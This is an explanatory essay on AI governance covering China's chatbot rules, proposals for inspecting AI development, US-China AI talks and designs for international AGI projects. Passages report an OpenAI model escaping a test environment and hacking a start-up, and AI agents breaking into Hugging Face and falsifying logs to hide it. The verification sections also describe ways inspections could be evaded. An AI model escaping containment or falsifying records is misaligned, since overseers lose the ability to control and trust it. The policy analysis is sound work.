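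Only the Pentagon has the records that could settle the matter. By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, it had not released its findings. The Pentagon is investigating itself, as the Soviet authorities did at Sverdlovsk, but American reporters have been able to question officials and publish what they learned. The families have no legal claim in the United States because American compensation law does not cover foreigners harmed in combat abroad.

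### China's rules and inspections

China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator has accepted hundreds of services.

Chinese officials can also inspect the companies, which must then explain the source and size of their training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. The companies must provide technical help if officials need it, and officials must keep the companies' trade secrets confidential. If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can suspend its service. No American federal agency has a comparable standing right to examine how a company trained its model.

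A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires companies to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. These tests are much better suited to political censorship than to finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

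The 2023 rules also do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. A Chinese developer could train a dangerous system and run it internally without the assessment that a public chatbot needs. No independent evaluator has continuing access to Chinese models while companies are developing them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities and research institutes, conducts research and represents China abroad, but it does not inspect developers. US law has much the same gap, and the United States relies on companies to give testers access.

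Chinese leaders may be starting to address this. The country's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

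Chinese officials can act as quickly as American ones, and often without publishing an order. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an AI chip made by the American firm Nvidia. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, several Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs of exam papers. Nobody published an instruction, so it is unclear whether the companies were obeying one.

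In one respect, the Chinese government has less control over foreign users' access to AI than the American government does. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the Chinese government cannot take them away as the American government took away Fable. For the same reason, the Chinese government could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

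### Who has checked the two governments

Much of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the American press. Bloomberg published the secret Commerce letter within four days, CNBC reported the approval of customer lists, and Politico revealed the request to withhold models from Britain. The courts gave Anthropic a partial remedy against the Pentagon.

Congress has been slower. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a Democrat and a Republican introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026 after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a start-up. A law could replace improvised export letters with published standards and a right to a hearing, though probably not for users abroad. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and from January 2027 they can subpoena the Pentagon's records on Minab.

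Market pressure also limits the American government. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement over Fable partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. This is the market accountability that Grant and Keohane describe. It is one of the few kinds of accountability that foreign customers can apply, though it does not help people in Minab, who were never customers.

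In China, businesses and academics have had some influence on rules before they take effect. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After public consultation, the regulator asked them only to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. Chinese law lets a company sue a regulator, but the Communist Party leads the courts, and no court has publicly overruled the government on its control of AI models. Domestic reporters work under censorship, which would make an investigation like Bloomberg's very risky.

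Outsiders have therefore exposed some of the worst Chinese abuses. In 2019 Human Rights Watch, an American campaign group, reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, where the authorities had detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app was part of a data system, much simpler than today's AI, that flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the report, and that October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate it.

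## Proposals for who should inspect AI development

The United States and China each supervise their own AI companies, and neither has any right to inspect the other's. If the two governments agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might collect that evidence, but they disagree about whether the inspectors should work for a rival government or for an international body.

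### What an inspector would have to check

Suppose governments agree that no company may release a very large model until it has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking such rules into four tasks. Inspectors would confirm that the company trained its declared model as it described, and that the test results were genuine. They would account for all other work in known data centres, in case the company was training another model there. They would also search for undeclared data centres. In Iraq and Iran, IAEA inspectors measured declared uranium well but missed secret plants, so this search may be the hardest task.

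Most proposals begin with chips, because software is easy to copy and hide. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt universities and small firms. They also warn that following a technical rule does not prove that a model is safe. Inspectors might show that a company had kept its training run below an agreed size, but someone would still have to show that models of that size were safe enough.

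Their study describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide evidence largely independent of the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own work | A government could tamper with the chip or its design | Simple versions exist, but not ones that could resist a determined state |
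| Network taps | Sealed devices read the data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | A company could design its code or data to fool the rerun | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Only a few loyal people may know | Could start soon |
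| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | People can lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | In use already |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance, and that several together would make up for each other's faults. The benefit of combining layers depends on how independent they are. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, at least one would succeed 78 per cent of the time. But a government that confined the project to a small, loyal team would lower all three chances at once. The Soviet germ weapons programme was far larger than that, and it still ran for many years before an important member defected.

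### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. The cameras would show whether anyone had moved the chips, as IAEA cameras do for spent nuclear fuel. These measures require no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

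A chip might also prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to reply from a different machine, so the method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

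Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check that the results match. The inspectors would need a computing facility that both governments trusted with their companies' secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. In the simplest form of training, chips working on a model with a trillion weights exchange about two terabytes of data at each step, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow each group of, say, 128 chips a connection fast enough for text but too slow for training with other groups. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But engineers are finding ways to train models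 with much less communication, which would weaken the limit.

Other tools would let governments check a model without seeing its secrets. Some chips already have a protected area that runs only programs both sides have approved, so a foreign inspector could test a model without being able to copy it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to keep out a powerful government. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, inside a casing that would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

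### How a counting error could hide a cluster

Counting chips is similar to the IAEA's accounting for uranium. In a hypothetical example, manufacturers have made 10 million AI chips, owners have reported scrapping 400,000, and inspectors find 9.5 million at declared sites.

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found

10,000,000 − 400,000 − 9,500,000 = 100,000

The missing chips are only 1 per cent of production, but if each carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that size. Even if the count were 99.9 per cent accurate, 10,000 chips would still be missing, and they could do the same work in about ten months.

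An owner could take 100,000 working chips to a secret site and record them as scrapped, and the accounts would still balance. Inspectors would therefore have to watch owners destroy old chips, as chemical weapons inspectors watch governments destroy shells.

The same problem arises inside a declared data centre. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would be enough to run 5,000 chips all month.

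Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. They come in whole units with serial numbers and do not stick to the inside of pipes, so an honest count could in principle match the records exactly. But nobody has kept a complete register of the chips already sold. A country with poor records might be unable to account for thousands of chips that had failed, and rivals might assume it had hidden them, as they did with Iraq's missing weapons.

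Inspectors can also check electricity use. 100,000 chips using 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, would need 150 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. But if the owner divided them among 20 sites, each site would use only 7.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. As it becomes easier to train one model across many sites, searching for suspicious buildings becomes less useful. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips from the factory to be more reliable, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

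### Three proposals

The most intrusive proposal is for American and Chinese inspectors to work inside each other's AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call. Eight days later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued that governments could rely on people instead of waiting for new tools.

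Under "whole-lab inspection", inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question staff. They could read internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They might use AI to search this material for violations. Inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI systems may do research without a human or on which abilities a company may improve after a model's initial training.

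Much of the evidence would come from the company's own records, which people or AI models could falsify. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Inspectors would need copies of the logs that neither the company nor its models could alter.

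Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new international inspectorate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026). It would resemble the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has long experience of inspecting private companies. It would also borrow from the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which has a worldwide network of 337 facilities, most of them stations that detect signs of explosions. A similar network for AI would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with readings that companies supplied voluntarily. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere.

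An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is attractive because no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this reluctance to violators' powerful allies, but potential accusers also had their own secrets to protect.

Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. If the network took monthly readings from 500 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the readings, inspectors would have 60 false alarms a year to investigate. A less sensitive trigger would produce fewer false alarms but make violations easier to hide. The nuclear test monitors are not a precedent for automatic inspections, because under their treaty a member must request an inspection and 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must approve it. The treaty has also never entered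 into force.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She asks which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI, judging each by its technical difficulty, the cooperation it requires, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. She works through three examples in detail:

- A public database of news, patents, research papers and shipping records is highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts check it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
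- Voluntary reporting is moderately feasible. Developers already publish descriptions of their models and could add details of computing use, accidents and outside audits.
- A compulsory inventory of the hardware in every data centre has low feasibility for now, because no authority exists that could demand it.

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, not how much cheating it would detect. The database could start soonest but would contain only information that had leaked or that companies had chosen to publish. The inventory has the lowest rating, although inspectors need it before they can count chips.

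### Keeping companies' secrets

AI Frontiers accepts that whole-lab inspection would expose companies' secrets to a rival country, but argues that little would change because spies can already steal them. AI companies do have weak defences against a capable state, but an inspector with permanent access to the code could lawfully read nearly all of it, while a spy gets only some of the information and risks arrest. The country in the lead would lose more from inspection than its rival would.

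The essay cites American and Soviet missile inspections as a precedent, but those inspectors had much less access. They could not even enter the missile factories they monitored, and the treaty worked partly because they could learn so little.

An international inspectorate could limit the damage by telling governments only whether a company was keeping to the rules, but it would have trouble keeping its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who had seen inside several companies would be very valuable to a competitor. The OPCW also makes most of its staff leave after seven years, and a similar rule for AI inspectors would put them on the job market while their knowledge was still fresh. A long ban on working for competitors might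 help, because AI changes so quickly that old secrets soon lose their value, but the inspectorate would have to pay for it.

Krawec's public database poses little threat to trade secrets. But hardware inventories would have to be confidential, as nuclear declarations are, because they would reveal where a country's most important computers were. Iran's complaints about the IAEA show how a government may react if it thinks an inspectorate has helped its enemies choose targets.

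### Finding hidden sites and getting in

All three proposals would depend on outside information to find a secret data centre. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips in declared projects, then checking satellite images and electricity use. That should work fairly well while a few companies supply most of the world's advanced chips, but less well for a country that makes its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the Nvidia chips Washington allows them to buy, as China tries to build its own supply. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind. Even so, inspectors would need access to China's chip factories as well as its AI companies.

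The proposed monitoring network would have a similar gap. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not a government reports it, but electricity and cloud-computing records come from companies and governments, which could leave out a secret site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues partly make up for this by relying on national intelligence. In their treaty data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with other countries' satellites and sensors were in agreements between two states. They suggest putting such a clause in an AI treaty with many members, so that smaller countries would also benefit from a protection that only the superpowers have negotiated so far.

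The public database might be more effective than its modest design suggests. An exiled opposition group, not an inspector, revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and a disgruntled builder or a local newspaper could similarly reveal a data centre. Such a clue would help inspectors decide where to look, but they would still need permission to enter.

Governments can refuse or delay inspections under any of these arrangements. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the site contained. This would make it easier to accuse a government of a violation, but other governments would still have to decide on a penalty. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026, and the United States and China would be no easier to punish than Iran.

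AI Frontiers proposes that if either country refused inspections, the other should slow its AI development with export controls, sabotage of its suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. The threat of these measures might persuade a government to cooperate, but carrying them out would be dangerous because the target might see an attack on its computers as the start of a war. An attack could also destroy the evidence inspectors needed, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did.

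### Capture by one member

Rival governments' inspectors do not claim to be neutral, so neither government could corrupt them in the way the United States used the UN's inspectors in Iraq. The risk is instead that the two governments would agree on terms that suit themselves. Britain would have an interest in the outcome because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Chinese inspectors visited DeepMind, Britain might have duties as a host but no vote on the agreement, like the European countries that hosted American missiles.

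A new inspectorate could give other countries a vote, but it would be as vulnerable as the OPCW to pressure from its largest funder. It would also recruit many of its experts from the companies it inspected, and most of the leading ones are American. Even if inspections were triggered automatically, a powerful member that could not block a particular inspection might still influence the threshold for triggering one. Compulsory contributions paid in advance and published rules for triggers would help.

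The risk of Krawec's tools being captured depends on who runs them. Several independent groups could keep copies of a public database and correct one another, but companies would control what they reported voluntarily. Krawec suggests starting a verification research programme inside an existing body, perhaps the OECD's AI partnership, and wants it to promote cooperation between the United States and China. But China does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and might reasonably doubt that the programme was neutral.

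Baker and colleagues see a further danger in tools that can enforce rules as well as check them. If a chip's security features let someone switch it off remotely, whoever held the key could disable another country's computers. The researchers recommend that several parties approve any such shutdown, an idea also found in proposals for shared control of model weights.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

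American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held under those talks, though officials had also met about AI in Geneva in 2024. Bessent led the American delegation, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the Chinese one. Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. But the talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would be hard to negotiate a count of the world's AI chips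 without discussing who may buy them.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved the dialogue and the incident channel at a summit in Washington later that month. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Trump also ruled out anything like whole-lab inspection. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said, "I'm not looking to open it up." He also said that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not slow down.

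Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control explains his reluctance, since inspections would show China how American companies keep their lead. But a lead of a year or so would give the United States a reason to make a deal while it had something to offer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that Trump's confidence in the lead made him more willing to talk, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan still considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

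Even the incident channel needs institutions that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and probably assign technical staff. A government that received a warning would also have no way to check it, whereas the United States and Russia could use satellites and inspectors to check the missile notices they exchanged under New START.

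Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer studied a target or simply approved the computer's suggestion.

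The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue, a separate meeting of officials, for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the officials met as planned or agreed on anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

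## Proposals to limit the power of whoever controls advanced AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, somebody would have to enforce the limits on every other country and company, and that enforcer would be very powerful. But without limits, a single government or company might gain just as much power by building the most capable systems first. Some critics of AI treaties mainly fear a permanent world tyranny, while others think one country's dominance is the greater danger and have designed international projects to prevent it.

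### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The critics mainly argue against a worldwide halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to postpone, possibly for decades, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that has long warned that such AI could wipe out humanity.

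The proposed treaty would limit how many computing operations a developer can use to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

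If each of those 16 chips did 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would need about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The chip rule would therefore prevent large secret training runs fairly well, but a small group could still do some training that requires approval without asking for it.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that ran the treaty, and they might later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join the treaty willingly, and suggest economic sanctions against those that don't. They think the two powers could suppress other countries' AI development enough to remove the threat.

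### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

Critics of a halt, including economists and AI researchers, argue that the controls would have to keep expanding. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. As costs fall, more companies and countries can afford powerful systems, and ordinary computers may eventually be enough to build them. AI also has no clear boundary with other software. An agency that began by inspecting a few large data centres might end up supervising most of the world's computers.

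Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of using models, but better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train them. If that amount fell fivefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in less than three years. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline. They would reduce the number of computers that inspectors had to watch, but they would also give the enforcers a say in what scientists may study, which is unlikely to reassure people worried about tyranny.

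The critics also reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the reactors and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and no one has found a way to identify the dangerous ones without intruding on the rest. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would help, because inspectors could enforce the limit without reading anyone's code, but it would restrict all large training runs, dangerous or not.

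A halt might also last indefinitely. Researchers usually learn to control a technology by working with examples of it, so they may struggle to show that superintelligence is safe while the treaty forbids them to build anything close to it. Supporters of a halt reply that much of the danger comes from careless mistakes by companies racing each other, and that even a limited delay would lead them to make fewer of them. A fixed expiry date would help, because governments would have to agree again to keep the controls.

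Finally, a halt would need stronger enforcement than the nuclear treaties have had. Those treaties did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and one country that ignored an AI treaty might build the system that everyone else had given up. The enforcers would therefore need the power to coerce even strong states. Past inspectorates offer little reassurance, because none has had that much power.

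Under the proposed treaty, the two governments on the Executive Council would be more likely to become tyrants than an international bureaucracy would. Each could punish the other by resuming its own AI development, but a third country that objected to their decisions would have nowhere to appeal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think it creates less than the current race does.

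Neither side can measure the risks it is comparing. In simplified form, a treaty makes the world safer if:

p₀ − p₁ > w × (t₁ − t₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an AI catastrophe without and with the treaty, t₀ and t₁ are the chances of a lasting tyranny without and with it, and w is how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Suppose the treaty cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent but raised the chance of tyranny from 3 to 8 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the treaty would be worth having, because the 6-point fall in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh the 5-point rise in the chance of tyranny. If tyranny were one and a half times as bad, that rise would count as 7.5 points, and the treaty would do more harm than good.

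Some critics of a treaty think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might involve vast suffering. Supporters can reply that the risk of tyranny without a treaty is higher than the critics assume, since an AI race could also end with one government in permanent control.

### The case against one dominant state

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, tentatively favours a project that several democracies would run together in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He worries that a president who controlled such a system alone might no longer need the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an unlawful order.

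According to *China can reel in the runaway world* (Lagardien, 2026), Donald Trump, by contrast, wrote on social media in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Even people who trust him have reason to worry about relying on the president alone, because his successors would inherit the same control. There is also a danger of war, because if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it finished building it.

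MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than any one of its members, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. He also thinks that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a majority of a group is unlikely to want it. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than 0.1 per cent.

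That calculation is too optimistic, because authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. It also gives each leader one vote, whereas MacAskill's plan gives the American government more than half the votes, so the character of the other eight leaders would make no difference on ordinary decisions.

An international project could partly ease the fear of intrusive inspections. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that an international monopoly on advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring, although it might erode national sovereignty. Any large training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose, as with uranium mines under the Baruch Plan. But a monopoly also removes the competition that lets rival companies and governments check each other, and MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main doubts about his own plan.

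### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed support from other members holding at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these decisions, the threshold fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States could then make those decisions without European support, but not alone.

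The nine founders of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks a wider one may not be feasible.

| Who holds the shares | Share of the project | Votes |
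|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. Countries that stayed out of the project but kept to its limits would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would shut all other countries out of trade in AI.

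Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent of the profits, half divided equally among them and half by population. India, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1 per cent of the profits. This is more than most international bodies offer to people outside them, but it comes with almost no control.

### Why 52 per cent could become two-thirds

Most of the project's decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give an AI system or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so four could block a decision.

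The first of these two requirements could easily become meaningless. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent open to later investors, those shares would carry no votes. Assuming that the shares of countries in good standing did carry votes, the American share would be:

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent

This is just over two-thirds, so the founders' rule would be the only check on the United States. If the shares of countries in good standing carried no votes either, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 ÷ 67, or almost 78 per cent.

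The result depends heavily on who invests later. If countries bought just over one of the 23 percentage points, the United States would fall slightly below two-thirds and need another government's votes. If countries bought all 23 points, the nine founders would have 67 per cent between them, barely enough to pass a major decision without outside support.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the founders' rule and counts treaty amendments as major decisions, so the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself if companies held the 23 per cent. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The original Intelsat avoided the problem by requiring a fixed percentage of votes in addition to the American ones.

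Even with the founders' rule, the United States would need the votes of only five of the eight allies, all of which depend heavily on American military protection. When the United States wanted to dismiss José Bustani from the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2002, 47 other governments voted with it. The rule would also only let allies block decisions. They would need American votes to dismiss the project's managers or punish the American government.

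China would have even less influence. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. MacAskill would invite China to join as an ordinary member and would leave Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join. But if China bought all 23 per cent, it would still have less than half as many votes as the United States and too few to block a major decision. It might reasonably prefer to build its own system, which would restart the race.

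### What would stop a host from seizing the data centres

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so an American president could wait until AGI existed and then send troops into the data centres. MacAskill proposes two defences. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that no one could decrypt them unless six agreed.

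His plan doesn't specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If it could, each founder would have a strong defence, but a mistake by any of the nine governments could shut down the project. If each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a needless shutdown in any year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 17 per cent. If several founders had to agree, the host would have more time to disconnect the switches.

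Chips that stopped working unless the founders kept renewing their permission would be safer, because cutting the cables would then shut the system down. However, such chips would have to resist the host government's own engineers, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing hardware could keep out a powerful state.

Dividing the weights has a similar limitation. It protects stored copies, but a model that is answering questions normally has readable weights in its chips' memory, and a government that captured a running data centre might copy them. The government could also retrain the model, especially if the company that built it was American and its engineers cooperated. If the original training had taken three months on all the project's chips, repeating it on the half in the United States would take about six months.

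The other founders could respond by cutting off supplies. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Losing these supplies would be a serious threat to a government that will need new chips for years. But the chips it had already seized would keep working, and the government might achieve what it wanted before they wore out. A government that seized one of the Baruch Plan's nuclear plants would still have had to build a bomb, whereas one that seized a working AGI system could use it almost at once.

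MacAskill's defences would therefore make a seizure slower and more visible, but probably would not prevent one. They would work best before AGI existed, while the United States still needed its allies' chips, money and researchers. The United States also depended on other countries for Intelsat. It accepted a 40 per cent cap on its votes when permanent agreements replaced the original ones in 1973, partly because satellites were useless without ground stations abroad. MacAskill would settle the permanent terms within five years of AGI arriving, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and by then the United States might have little reason to make concessions.

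### National institutes, shareholders and trading partners

Other designs avoid a single international owner. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies' security and management, and could halt development if the risks were too high.

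These institutes already have some of the experts needed, but each belongs to a government. An American institute would find it hard to stop an American company whose work the president supported. A foreign institute might be more willing, but the treaty would have to give it the right to examine the model. The British institute has no such right, which is why the Trump administration could interrupt its access in September 2026.

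Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, suggested in 2025 that private companies should keep developing AGI but let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. This "open global investment" would need no new international body and would give foreigners a claim on the profits. Each company would answer to its shareholders and to its home country's government and courts.

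Under Bostrom's model, foreigners with enough shares could vote out the company's managers but not the government that regulated it. Foreign shareholders could not have stopped the American order against Fable and Mythos, for example. They could sue for compensation if the government seized their company, but only under laws that the same government could change. People too poor to buy shares would have no say.

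In Foreign Affairs in December, Trager (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposed a standards body. He thinks governments could set it up within months, whereas a binding treaty on the pace of AI is very unlikely for now. The body would set rules for governments to put into national law, such as requiring companies to accept outside safety tests and allowing AI to improve itself only under strict human supervision. It would certify countries that adopted the rules and name those that did not, and members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. It would have no inspectors in companies, but could collect data from firms that supply computing power and from developers who agreed to share it.

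Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. It began with a short paragraph in a 1989 summit declaration and has grown from 16 to 40 members. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* explains that countries assess each other, and those that fall short may go on a "grey list", which can deter investors and make banking more expensive. Blacklisting is much harsher because foreign banks often stop doing business in the country. In May, Fortune (2026) had published a similar argument that finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure.

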